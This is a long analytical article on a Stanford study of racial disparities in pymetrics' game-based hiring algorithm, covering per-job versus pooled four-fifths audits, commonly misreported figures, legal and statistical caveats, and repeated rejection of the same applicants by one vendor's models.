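| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Every group passed the bias audit. The tool recommended Black applicants at nine-tenths of the rate for white applicants, which is consistent with what pymetrics had reported about its own models.

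The last column is an average across positions, with larger positions counting for more. It is lower than the pooled ratio because it compares each group with whichever group did best at each position. White applicants did best overall but not at every position, so their average is 0.96, not 1.00. Black applicants are much closer to the passing threshold by this measure, at 0.84, but they still pass.

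### The results for each job

When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.62 percent) and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.32 percent). Very few positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic or white applicants.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications | Share of the group's applicants | Shortfall in recommendations |
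|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 10.62% | 25.87% | 30.70% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 47 | 5.32% | 14.74% | 18.53% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 6 | 0.80% | 1.56% | 2.03% | 647 |
| White | 4 | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.09% | 1,519 |

For comparison, the researchers cite Kline, Rose and Walters's large experiment with fictitious applications, which found discrimination against distinctively Black names at about 7 percent of positions. The two figures are similar, but only the experiment isolated a cause.

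The failing positions make up about a tenth of all positions but account for a quarter of Black applications because they attracted more applicants. On average, each of the 82 received about 490 applications from people who said they were Black, while a typical tested position received about 200 at most. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, since a gap is easier to establish when many people have applied. About 19 of the 82 account for 80 percent of the Black applications to failing positions. If these positions were still in use, an employer or a regulator could deal with most of the problem by examining those 19 or so jobs.

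The shortfall is the number of additional applications the tool would have recommended if, at each failing position, it had recommended the group at the same rate as the most-selected group, rather than at four-fifths of that rate. It excludes smaller gaps at passing positions. The Asian shortfall is larger in absolute terms because there were many more Asian applications. As a share of each group's applications, the Black shortfall is about twice as large, at 7.45 percent compared with 3.75 percent.

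The shortfall also shows how far the failing positions fall below the four-fifths line. Dividing the 11,513 missing recommendations by the 39,986 Black applications to those positions gives an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the average gap is 25 points. A job exactly at the four-fifths line cannot have a gap of more than 20 points, even if the tool recommends everyone in the most-selected group. If that group's selection rate were 65 percent, a 29-point gap would leave Black applicants with a rate of 36 percent, an impact ratio of 0.55.

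These failures are large enough to explain the whole pooled gap between Black and white applicants. Adding the missing recommendations would raise the pooled Black selection rate from 52.5 percent to about 60 percent, slightly above the white rate of 58.3 percent. It could exceed the white rate because the most-selected group at a failing position was not always white, and because Black and white applicants applied for different mixes of jobs.

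The researchers expect their counts to understate the problem. People who did not report their race also applied to the failing positions, and some positions the researchers could not test would presumably have failed.

### Why "26 percent of Black applicants" is wrong

About 26 percent of the applications that Black people submitted went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. This is the study's best-known figure, and it is often misreported as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is higher, at 30.7 percent. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures are 14.7 percent of applications and 18.5 percent of applicants.

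The two shares differ because some people apply more than once. For example, if one person applies only to a job that passes, and another applies to two jobs that pass and one that fails, then a quarter of the applications went to a failing job, but half of the applicants applied to one. The difference is modest in the pymetrics data because 84 percent of applicants applied to only one position.

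Stanford HAI made the error in the research team's own plain-language summary, writing that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the system discriminated against their group. Dunham repeated the figures in nearly the same form. The headline of Lichtenberg's article reads "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias", although the article gives both shares correctly, as does HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers. The error makes the finding look smaller than it is.

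Both percentages count everyone who applied to a failing position, including those the tool recommended. Reading either as the share of Black people wrongly turned away would therefore be a more serious mistake. The shortfall in recommendations, 7.45 percent of Black applications, is closer to what most readers want to know, but it cannot show which applicants would have been recommended.

Two different figures, both about 40,000 by coincidence, are also in circulation. Lichtenberg's "nearly 40,000" is the number of Black applications to failing positions. The 40,000 in Stanford HAI's summary and Dunham's article refers to the combined Black and Asian shortfall of 40,833.

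### Race and sex together

Sex alone made little difference. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women, and one showed it against men. Those 17 positions received 0.56 percent of women's applications.

The researchers then divided each racial group by sex and compared each of the eight resulting groups with the one that had the highest selection rate at that position.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications | Share of the group's applicants | Shortfall in recommendations |
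|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 56 | 8.48% | 43.84% | 50.78% | 7,838 |
| Black men | 71 | 9.67% | 35.43% | 40.65% | 8,610 |
| Asian women | 57 | 6.70% | 19.61% | 24.88% | 16,602 |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.23% | 19.47% | 24.61% | 24,434 |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the racial disparities are similar for men and women, which fairly describes the share of positions that fail. But the share of applications that went to failing positions is much higher than in the analysis by race alone, especially for Black women. More than half of the Black women in the data applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women. For Black women and Black men combined, about 39 percent of applications went to failing positions, compared with 26 percent when the researchers looked only at race.

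Much of this increase probably comes from a stricter comparison. Suppose the tool recommends 60 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants for a job. The ratio is 0.83, and the job passes. If the tool recommends 64 percent of white men and 56 percent of white women, Black applicants must now be compared with white men. The ratio drops to 0.78, and the job fails even though the tool's recommendations haven't changed. Smaller groups also have less stable selection rates, so the highest rate among eight groups is more likely to be due to luck than the highest among four.

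Splitting Black applicants by gender also makes some failures harder to detect. A job with 40 Black applicants may have only 15 who are women, too few to show any but a very large gap. This would explain why a smaller share of positions fails for Black women than for Black applicants as a whole, while a larger share of applications is affected. The stricter comparison probably pushed some very large jobs below the passing threshold, and the smaller numbers removed some small jobs from the count of failures.

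None of this makes the result for Black women an artefact. Their average impact ratio across positions was 0.803, just above the threshold, so an auditor should expect many individual jobs to fall below it.

### How a passing average can contain failing jobs

The researchers usually explain the difference between the pooled and separate results with an example involving two kinds of job. Stanford HAI's summary describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Bana gave Smith a similar example and added, "That's roughly the pattern we found."

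The arithmetic behind the story is correct. The table below uses the same finance job as the earlier calculation. The warehouse job attracts mostly Black applicants, and the tool favours them there.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.20 |
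| Both jobs pooled | 700 of 1,200 (58%) | 680 of 1,200 (57%) | 0.97 |

The pooled selection rates are almost equal, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap. Yet Black applicants for the finance job are only two-thirds as likely as white applicants to be recommended. The pooled rates are so close partly because most Black applicants applied for the job in which they did well. If 600 people from each group had applied for each job, with the same selection rates, the pooled ratio would have been 0.91, which would still have passed.

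The researchers grouped the positions into broad occupational categories and calculated impact ratios for each. The ratio for Black applicants is below 1 in every category in their table. These results give little support to the idea that the tool favours Black applicants in some occupations strongly enough to offset failures in others.

The table also has no row for warehouse work, even though hand labourers and material movers, the code that covers much of it, are the most common occupation in the pymetrics records, at 12.67 percent. About half of the occupational codes are missing. Black applicants may have done better than white applicants at some warehouse jobs, but the published results by occupation cannot confirm it.

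The counts for white applicants are further evidence that reversals are unlikely to be the main reason the pooled result looked acceptable. If strong preferences in opposite directions were common, many positions should show adverse impact against white applicants, but only four do. Milder reversals must exist, since white applicants were not the most-selected group everywhere. In the invented warehouse job, for example, white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.83, so the job would pass.

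A simpler explanation doesn't require a reversal. For example, if ten jobs each had 100 white and 100 Black applicants, the tool might recommend 60 white applicants for every job, but 55 Black applicants for each of nine jobs and 33 for the tenth.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 0.92 |
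| The tenth job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 33 of 100 (33%) | 0.55 |
| All ten jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 528 of 1,000 (53%) | 0.88 |

Black applicants do worse than white applicants at all of these jobs, yet the vendor still passes the audit comfortably. The result also resembles the real data more closely than the warehouse example does. One job in ten fails, and that failure is severe. The pooled Black selection rate is about 53 percent.

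Bommasani and colleagues found that grouping jobs by occupation also hid nearly all of the failures. Only architecture and engineering showed adverse impact as a category, against both Black and Asian applicants. In the other categories, the averages passed despite the failing positions.

An employer that takes the warehouse story literally might ask the vendor whether the tool favours Black applicants for any kind of job, learn that it doesn't, and wrongly conclude that the average can be trusted. In the ten-job example, the vendor's answer would be true, but the tenth job would still have a ratio of 0.55, which the employer could see only in the figures for that job.

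## What the disparities do and do not prove

Several accounts of the Stanford study describe its findings as discrimination, a stronger word than the paper uses. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that the system "discriminated against" Black and Asian applicants. In HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought*, Adam DeRose wrote that it did so "on the basis of race". The summary line of Dunham's article describes tools that pass audits "while still discriminating by race and role". In the paper, Bommasani and colleagues write of "adverse impact" and "racial disparities", and caution that such evidence does not necessarily make an employer's conduct illegal.

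The paper's word, "disadvantages", describes the findings better than "discriminates". In everyday speech, to discriminate is to treat someone worse because of their race, but a pymetrics model never receives an applicant's race and gives the same score to any two people who play its games the same way. Under US law, an unequal result can count as discrimination without any intent, but only if the employer cannot justify it, and the researchers had no evidence about justification.

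Stanford HAI also wrote that these tools "increase racial bias". Showing an increase would require a comparison with how the same employers would have chosen without the tool, and the pymetrics data contain no such comparison.

### Three steps in a disparate impact case

US courts handle a disparate impact claim in three steps. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) traces these steps to Title VII and a 1975 Supreme Court case, *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*. The plaintiffs must first show that a particular practice screens out a protected group disproportionately. Lawyers call this a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by pointing to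 a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt, though very few win this way.

Suppose a bank's tool recommends 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants for a finance job. Those rates could get the challengers past the first step. The bank might reply with records showing that high scorers make better analysts. The challengers might then produce another model that picks good analysts equally well and recommends 55 percent of the Black applicants.

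The Stanford results bear only on the first step, and even there a court would have to weigh them. In 1988 the Supreme Court called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. A ratio below 0.8 can be enough for a prima facie case but sometimes isn't, especially when few people applied. A ratio above 0.8 does not protect an employer. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, add that challengers must compare the right populations and show that the practice caused the result. That link is easier to show for a tool like this one than for most hiring practices, because a single model scored everyone who applied for a given job.

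On the third step, Bommasani and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether a less discriminatory model was available, because they did not see how pymetrics developed its models. There are reasons to think one often was. The company's software already searched many versions of each model, and the company told the Northeastern auditors that it would retrain any model that failed in use. Raghavan and Kim cite research finding that models of similar accuracy can differ widely in their racial gaps. HR Dive cites a 2020 working paper in which MIT researchers found that a hiring algorithm could improve both the diversity and the quality of the applicants it selects. But none of this shows that a less discriminatory model existed for any particular one of the 82 failing jobs.

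### Small groups and the luckiest group

A low impact ratio means little when few people apply. If 30 white and 30 Black people apply for a job, and the tool has a 60 percent chance of recommending each of them, it will recommend 18 from each group on average. But it may easily recommend 20 white and 15 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Chance alone would put the Black applicants' ratio below 0.8 about 14 percent of the time. A regulator who looked only at whether either group's ratio was below 0.8 would wrongly flag this even-handed tool at about 28 percent of such jobs.

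The researchers' second condition, statistical significance, removes most of these errors. With 20 and 15 recommendations, z is about 1.3, below the 1.96 threshold. A split of 20 and 13 would also fall short, but 20 and 12 would just pass. But the test also misses many real gaps. If the tool's true selection rates were 60 percent for white applicants and 42 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70, the test would detect the gap less than a third of the time in a sample of this size. For jobs with few applicants, the study is therefore more likely to have missed real failures than to have reported false ones.

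The law review article *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* makes the opposite complaint, that significance tests have little practical value with very large datasets, and argues that courts should ask instead whether a gap is reasonable. This complaint has less force against the Stanford count, because a gap counted only if it also brought the ratio below 0.8.

Comparing each group with whichever group did best tends to exaggerate disparities, because the top group's lead is partly due to chance. If four groups of 30 people all had a true selection rate of 60 percent, the top group would reach about 69 percent on average, and the other three would average about 57 percent. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher would be roughly 0.82, even though the tool treats everyone alike. With 3,000 people in each group, the ratio would be 0.98.

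The four-fifths rule required the researchers to compare each group with the most successful one. This comparison distorts their averages more than their counts. The average ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants probably overstates their disadvantage somewhat, because even white applicants, who did best overall, average only 0.96 by the same measure. As for the counts, if four groups of equal size were treated equally, chance alone would put a given group far enough behind the leader to pass the z threshold about 6 percent of the time, rather than the 5 percent the test assumes. The distortion grows at stricter thresholds, but by this estimate it would still produce only about six false alarms among the 82 positions.

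### The correction for many tests

Before the researchers corrected for running hundreds of tests, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The correction cut that number by 54 and had a much greater effect on the results for Hispanic applicants.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 |
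| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The Hispanic figures suggest that the finding is not fragile, despite the drop. Hispanic applicants sent nearly as many applications as Black applicants did, so chance should produce a similar number of false alarms for both groups. Even if all 46 Hispanic cases were false alarms, and a similar number of the 136 Black cases were too, about 90 Black cases would remain, slightly more than the researchers kept.

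The correction removed 54 positions, but this also does not show that all their disparities were due to chance. The researchers dropped them because a group of that size would probably include many flukes, and they could not tell which ones.

The counts by occupation are relevant to the claim that the tool discriminates by "role". The table shows the results for Black applicants and omits three categories with fewer than 30 positions each.

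| Occupation | Positions tested | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 15 | 8 (17%) |
| Management | 34 | 9 | 5 (15%) |
| Business and finance | 115 | 24 | 16 (14%) |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 5 | 3 (7%) |
| Sales | 64 | 5 | 2 (3%) |
| No occupational code | 425 | 71 | 44 (10%) |

The disparities do vary by role if "role" means the individual job, because some jobs fail and most do not. The evidence that certain kinds of work are worse is weaker. Failures look more common in computing, management and finance than in sales. A gap as large as the one between computing and sales would occur by chance about one time in fifty, but the highest and lowest of several categories are likely to differ considerably by chance alone. More than half of the failing positions have no occupational code, and including them could change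 the pattern.

### Missing answers and applicants abroad

About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, perhaps partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. If an employer refused, its jobs drop out of the analysis without changing the ratios at other employers. The more serious worry is that, where pymetrics did ask, applicants who answered may have played its games differently from those who didn't.

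Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply for a job, and the tool recommends 60 percent of the white applicants and 54 percent of the Black applicants. The true ratio of the two rates is 0.90. If 400 people in each group report their race, and the tool recommended 240 of those white applicants and 180 of those Black applicants, the measured rates are 60 and 45 percent. The measured ratio is then 0.75, and the job fails.

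For missing survey answers to make the disparity look larger than it is, the tool must have recommended 60 percent of the Black applicants who did not answer and 45 percent of those who did, with no such difference among white applicants. It is hard to see why this would happen at many jobs. The survey came at the end of the games, presumably before applicants knew their results, so the recommendation could not have affected who answered. The opposite pattern would hide failures. The missing answers therefore make each ratio less certain but do not inflate the overall finding.

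The researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, and nobody knows how many of the other 974 would have failed.

A harder objection to answer is that some of the 82 failing positions may be outside the jurisdiction of US agencies and courts. Only 16 percent of applicants gave the United States as their country of residence, or about 35 percent of those who gave a country, while 54 percent gave none. Title VII does not generally protect an Indian citizen who applies for a job in Mumbai, and the researchers did not report their results by country. Sarah Bana, a co-author, told Smith that some positions in earlier research were overseas and so might not have been subject to US employment law, a caveat that also applies to her own study.

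Where applicants live could also affect the gaps. If most of the Asian applicants for a job live in India and most of the white applicants live in the United States, differences in schooling, language or devices between the two countries may explain part of the gap. The survey used the US government's racial categories, which the researchers acknowledge may not suit people elsewhere. An employer in London can still use an impact ratio to see which groups its tool rejects more often, but it cannot treat the result as a finding under US law.

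### Ability, final decisions and causes

A gap in selection rates does not show whether the tool chose well. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of the scores' validity, meaning how well they predict job performance. The finding of adverse impact stands because it requires neither measure, but without them the study cannot establish whether an employer could defend the gap.

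Employers also find the question hard to settle. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a model that predicts whether a new employee will stay for two years. The employer eventually learns whether the people it hired stayed, but it never learns whether the people it rejected would have. So it can't check the model's predictions about rejected applicants, and those predictions matter most to anyone who thinks the model is unfair.

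Psychologists also use "bias" in a narrower sense than newspapers do, calling a test biased if people from different groups who get the same score go on to perform differently on the job. A test can have adverse impact without this kind of bias if the groups differ in a skill the job requires. A test that recommends both groups equally often can still be biased if it picks good workers from one group and chooses almost at random from the other. The Stanford team had no records of job performance, so it could not check for this kind of bias.

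The researchers did not see whom the employers hired. Recruiters could undo a gap in a tool's recommendations, but only by favouring the disadvantaged group. If a tool recommends Black applicants at two-thirds of the white rate, and recruiters choose only from the recommended applicants, they would have to pick Black candidates at 1.2 times the white rate to bring the final ratio up to 0.8, and at 1.5 times to close the gap completely. Earlier research does not clearly show whether recruiters narrow or widen such gaps. Some studies that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that following an algorithm's advice led employers to better or less conventional applicants. Another, a 2024 study of a large company by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, found that people's decisions were more discriminatory when they worked with algorithmic recommendations than without them.

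The study also does not show why Black and Asian applicants scored lower at the failing jobs, and each possible explanation would call for a different remedy. Bana's guesses about the games and about the employees used to train the models remain untested, and differences in who applied may also explain the scores. According to the 1978 Guidelines, an employer that recruits heavily among a minority group may attract more applicants from that group and so change the group's selection rate without changing its test.

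All the data come from one vendor, whose method is unusual, and they end in 2022. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other kinds of screening, such as résumé screening, and the Financial Times' *AI tools lead to 'clear racial disparities' in job hiring* (2026) ends with that warning. DeRose, in HR Brew, called game-based screening popular but not dominant. The study is strong evidence that a vendor can pass a pooled audit while many of its jobs fail, because one clear case is enough to show this. However, it offers only weak evidence about how often other vendors' jobs fail or how Harver's current models perform.

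### Criticism of the four-fifths rule

The study also depends on the four-fifths rule, a threshold that nobody derived from evidence. Watkins and Chen trace it to guidance that California issued in 1972. By one account from the drafting, the committee wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not carry one out, so it chose a simple ratio. Some members wanted 70 percent and others wanted 90 percent, so they compromised on 80 percent. When federal agencies adopted the rule, the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. The agencies wrote at the time that they did not intend the figure as a legal definition.

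Watkins and Chen argue that computer scientists later turned the four-fifths rule into a definition of disparate impact. In 2015, researchers defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if one group's selection rate was no more than 0.8 times another's, and popular fairness-checking software adopted the formula. Developers who run this software may believe they have tested for disparate impact in the legal sense, but the software calculates one ratio and leaves out the comparison population, the causal link and the employer's defence. The federal office that used the rule in 1974 to decide which contractors to investigate has dropped it from its current compliance manual.

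Raghavan and Kim object that whether an employer passes depends heavily on how selective it is. If an employer hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails, although the gap is only half a percentage point. If another employer hires 90 percent of white applicants and 73 percent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.81 and the employer passes, although the gap is 17 percentage points. They doubt that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

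Pymetrics is closer to the second employer because its tool recommends more than half of all applicants. If the most-selected group's rate is 58 percent, a job can have a gap of 11 percentage points and still pass. The jobs that failed therefore have large gaps, so this criticism is no reason to dismiss them.

The passing average may depend on the cut-off the researchers chose, which is some reason to distrust it. They counted everyone above a score of 0.5 as recommended, but an employer with thousands of applicants may interview only those near the top. The pooled selection rates were 58.3 percent for white applicants and 52.5 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a small difference between their averages would produce those rates. Under the same assumption, a cut-off that only 30 percent of white applicants pass would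 give a ratio of 0.84, and one that only 10 percent pass would give about 0.77. At that last cut-off, the vendor could fail even the pooled test without any change to its models. The real scores may not follow bell curves, but Raghavan and Kim note more generally that a gap acceptable at one cut-off may be unacceptable at another.

They are most concerned about companies that use the rule as a target while building a model, as pymetrics did. Like the pymetrics bias group, they worry that the people in the test may differ from those who later apply. A developer can also make a model look better by adding stronger candidates from the disadvantaged group to the test data, or by keeping the test group so small that no gap reaches statistical significance. There is no sign that pymetrics did either, and its test groups had more than 10,000 players. But a company that builds a model to pass the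 test has little reason to find out why a gap exists once the model passes.

Raghavan and Kim want auditors to keep comparing selection rates. The comparison has the advantage of not relying on performance reviews, which may themselves be unfair to some employees. They propose that audits conducted before a tool is used also report how accurately the model predicts performance, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing for each group. A developer can check all of this on training data that records how people actually performed. The pymetrics method would need additional data, because its training data distinguished an employer's current high performers from past players of the games, whose job performance was unknown.

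### Responses from the vendor and the profession

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to questions from the Financial Times or, Lichtenberg reported, from Fortune. Marketplace could not reach pymetrics before publishing *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Bana told Marketplace that the company works to remove bias from its tool, but that the researchers still found racial bias in it.

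Bommasani and colleagues thank Frida Polli, a co-founder of pymetrics, among others, for help in obtaining and understanding the data, and they discussed their data cleaning with the company's data scientists. This makes it less likely that they misread the records in a basic way, but it does not mean that Polli or anyone else at the company accepts their conclusions.

The researchers could not tell whether the company's yearly checks caught the failing jobs or how soon those models were replaced, but Harver may know. It may also have validation studies for some of the models. Its best defence would combine such studies with the company's earlier argument that older hiring tests produce larger gaps. That argument alone would not meet the second legal step, because producing a smaller gap than a cognitive test does not show that the games are related to the job.

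Industrial psychologists, who design and check hiring tests, have long had methods for validating them. *I-O Psychology at a Crossroads*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, argues that validation is the only scientific framework for checking whether an AI tool predicts important job outcomes. Validation takes three main forms. A psychologist can show that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, that scores rise and fall with later performance, or that the test measures a trait the job demands. The first form hardly suits a game about inflating balloons, so pymetrics would have to rely on the other two.

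### Letting some rejected applicants through

In her interview with Smith, Bana advised employers to find out whom the algorithm screens in and out for each position, and ideally to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage to "see how they fare". An employer needs the random subset to learn whether the people the tool rejects would have done well. It can calculate an impact ratio without one, since it already knows whom the tool recommended.

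The employer could randomly select one in ten rejected applicants and interview them alongside the recommended ones, without telling interviewers which applicants the tool had rejected. If the interviewers judged 40 percent of the recommended applicants and 38 percent of the randomly selected ones worth hiring, the tool would be adding almost nothing, and the employer would struggle to justify any racial gap it caused. If the figures were 40 and 10 percent, the employer would have some evidence that the tool works.

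The employer could then compare the lottery group by race. If interviewers thought 30 percent of the rejected Black applicants were worth hiring but only 10 percent of the rejected white applicants, the tool would be rejecting good Black candidates in particular. Interviewers have biases of their own, so performance after hiring would be a better measure, but the employer would have to hire some of the lottery group and wait.

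An average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and the tool rejected about 1,000 of them. A one-in-ten lottery among those rejected would add about 100 interviews. If Black applicants made up the same share of those interviewed through the lottery as of the applications in the racial analysis, only nine or ten would be Black, too few to support a comparison by race. Combining the lotteries for many jobs would give larger numbers, but it would also bring back the averaging across jobs that hid the failures. The employer could not safely let in extra Black applicants alone, since choosing people by race would invite a claim of intentional discrimination. It could instead let through a larger share of everyone the tool rejects, or run the lottery for longer at its biggest jobs. Bana recommends repeating the check regularly in any case, because the work probably changes faster than the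 algorithm does.

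## Applicants rejected by every employer using the same vendor

An impact ratio measures how a tool treats groups of applicants for one job. Finding out whether multiple employers reject the same person requires linking their records, so a job-by-job audit would miss that pattern. Bommasani and colleagues could look for it because each applicant in the pymetrics data has one anonymous number across all the company's clients. About 534,000 people in the data applied to more than one position.

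The researchers are concerned about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. They expected it to cause systemic rejection, meaning that an applicant is rejected from every position they applied to. In this study, "every position" means every position that pymetrics screened, because the data don't include a person's other applications. The researchers also counted positions rather than employers, so four rejections could include several from one company.

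### One set of game results for many jobs

pymetrics stores each applicant's game results and reuses them for any application within the next 330 days. Someone who plays badly because of a headache or a noisy room therefore applies to every client with the same results for most of a year.

Employers usually have their own models, but 42 models served more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers shared at least one. An applicant to two such employers receives the same score twice, though they may expect two separate evaluations. The researchers found these cases by matching model numbers, so they may have missed copies of the same model that had different numbers.

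Identical models explain little of the overall pattern, because very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Applicants in a random sample were scored by an average of 1.23 models, while applicants in the full data sent an average of 1.24 applications, so most repeat applications seem to have been scored by a different model. If the vendor causes extra systemic rejections, it does so mainly because its models give high scores to similar ways of playing.

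### What independent decisions would produce

Some people would be rejected everywhere even if employers decided separately. On average, the tool rejected 41.8 percent of applicants for a position. If its decisions were independent, someone who applied to four positions would have about a 3 percent chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected from all four. In fact, 10 percent of the people who applied to four positions were rejected from all of them. That is about 3,600 people, compared with roughly 1,100 expected under independence.

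For ten applications, the same calculation gives 0.016 percent, but the observed rate was 4 percent. The 4 percent figure appears in the paper's abstract, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. With a sample this small, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 2.5 and 6 percent. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

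Using a single rejection rate for all positions understates how often chance alone would produce systemic rejection. Suppose half of all applicants apply to four jobs that each reject 60 percent of people, and the other half apply to four jobs that each reject 20 percent. The average rejection rate is 40 percent, which would suggest that 2.6 percent of applicants would be rejected from all four jobs. With the separate rates, the figure is 13 percent for the first half and 0.2 percent for the second, which averages 6.6 percent.

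The paper's own baseline avoids this problem by using each position's rejection rate:

baseline = the average, over all applicants, of r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Here k is the number of positions a person applied to, and r₁ to rₖ are the rejection rates at those positions. If Alice applied to three firms, the baseline is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected. The observed rate of systemic rejection was above this baseline at every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain, though comparing 10 percent with 3 percent probably exaggerates the excess.

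Applying to more positions also helped less than it would have if decisions were independent. At a constant rejection rate of 41.8 percent, each additional application would cut the risk of systemic rejection by 58 percent. Between four and ten applications, the observed systemic rejection rate fell by only about 14 percent per application.

More applicants were also recommended for every position they applied to than would have been if the decisions were independent. The total number of rejections is the same in both cases, but in the pymetrics data some people received a larger share of them.

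Part of the excess may reflect who applies repeatedly. People usually stop applying once they find a job, so those with four applications may include an unusually large share of people the tool had already rejected, even if each decision was independent.

### The comparison with fictitious applicants

To test whether hiring without a single vendor also produces more systemic rejection than the baseline, the researchers used the about 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters described in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Employers contacted about 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days, so the rejection rate was about 76 percent. The expected figures below are that rate raised to the power of the number of applications.

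| Number of applications | Fictitious applicants | Expected to fail everywhere | Observed to fail everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

These results are close to what independent decisions would produce, and chance could easily explain the differences. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by one vendor. Stanford HAI concluded that "market concentration matters", because candidates may be more likely to be shut out as one vendor comes to dominate an industry.

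The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because the experiment's design makes independence almost inevitable. Kline and colleagues generally sent each résumé to only one employer, so the Stanford team constructed repeat applicants by grouping résumés with the same name, race, sex, age bracket, degree status, clubs and pronouns. But the work history on each résumé came from employers near the job, and the high school was drawn at random from those nearby. Each "applicant" was therefore a name attached to several different backgrounds, and no particular strength or weakness carried over from one company to the next.

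The traits that did stay the same had little effect. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and an age over 40 lowered it by 0.6 points. If employers rejected half of the fictitious applicants 75 percent of the time and the other half 77 percent of the time, the share rejected by all four companies would be less than 0.05 percentage points higher than if all were rejected 76 percent of the time. That difference would be too small to detect in this experiment.

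The experiment also bypassed the kind of screening that pymetrics does. When an employer required a personality test or another assessment, Kline and colleagues gave answers chosen to pass, so even a test used by several companies could not have rejected the same fictitious person repeatedly. They also never used the same full name twice at one company, whereas a pymetrics applicant could apply for several jobs at the same employer.

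### Differences in ability

Applicants differ in ability, and this alone would make their rejections cluster. Suppose four employers use unrelated screening methods, and each rejects 17 percent of strong applicants and 67 percent of weak ones. If half the applicants are strong, the average rejection rate is 42 percent. About 20 percent of the weak applicants and almost none of the strong ones would be rejected by all four employers, or 10 percent of applicants overall. This matches the rate in the pymetrics data, even though the employers in this example share no vendor.

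Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability, which they concede "affects our finding of homogenization but not our finding of adverse impact".

The same problem arises in research on whether language models agree with one another too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined two earlier findings of excess agreement. One came from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which also simulated a labour market in which firms screen résumés with the same or different models. The earlier baselines for expected agreement accounted for each model's accuracy but not each question's difficulty. Two models that both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will agree often even if they have nothing else in common.

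Jo and colleagues analyzed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they accounted for differences in difficulty between questions, most of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. A weak job applicant is like a hard question, since several employers may reject that person for the same good reason.

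This adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. Researchers usually have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models are alike, their shared mistakes will make the questions look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 similar models trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they analysed only these models, the errors seemed unrelated. The similarity became visible only after they added models of other types.

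An analyst who judged applicants' ability from pymetrics scores alone would make the same mistake, treating any error shared by the company's models as a weakness in the applicant. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of hidden differences can explain any pattern of agreement. Measuring how much of the excess comes from the vendor therefore requires evidence from outside the pymetrics records, such as the applicants' later performance at work or their results with other vendors.

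The vendor probably causes some of these repeated rejections. All of a person's scores within the 330 days come from one session of games, so bad luck in that session affects every application. Unrelated tests taken on different days would not repeat the same bad luck.

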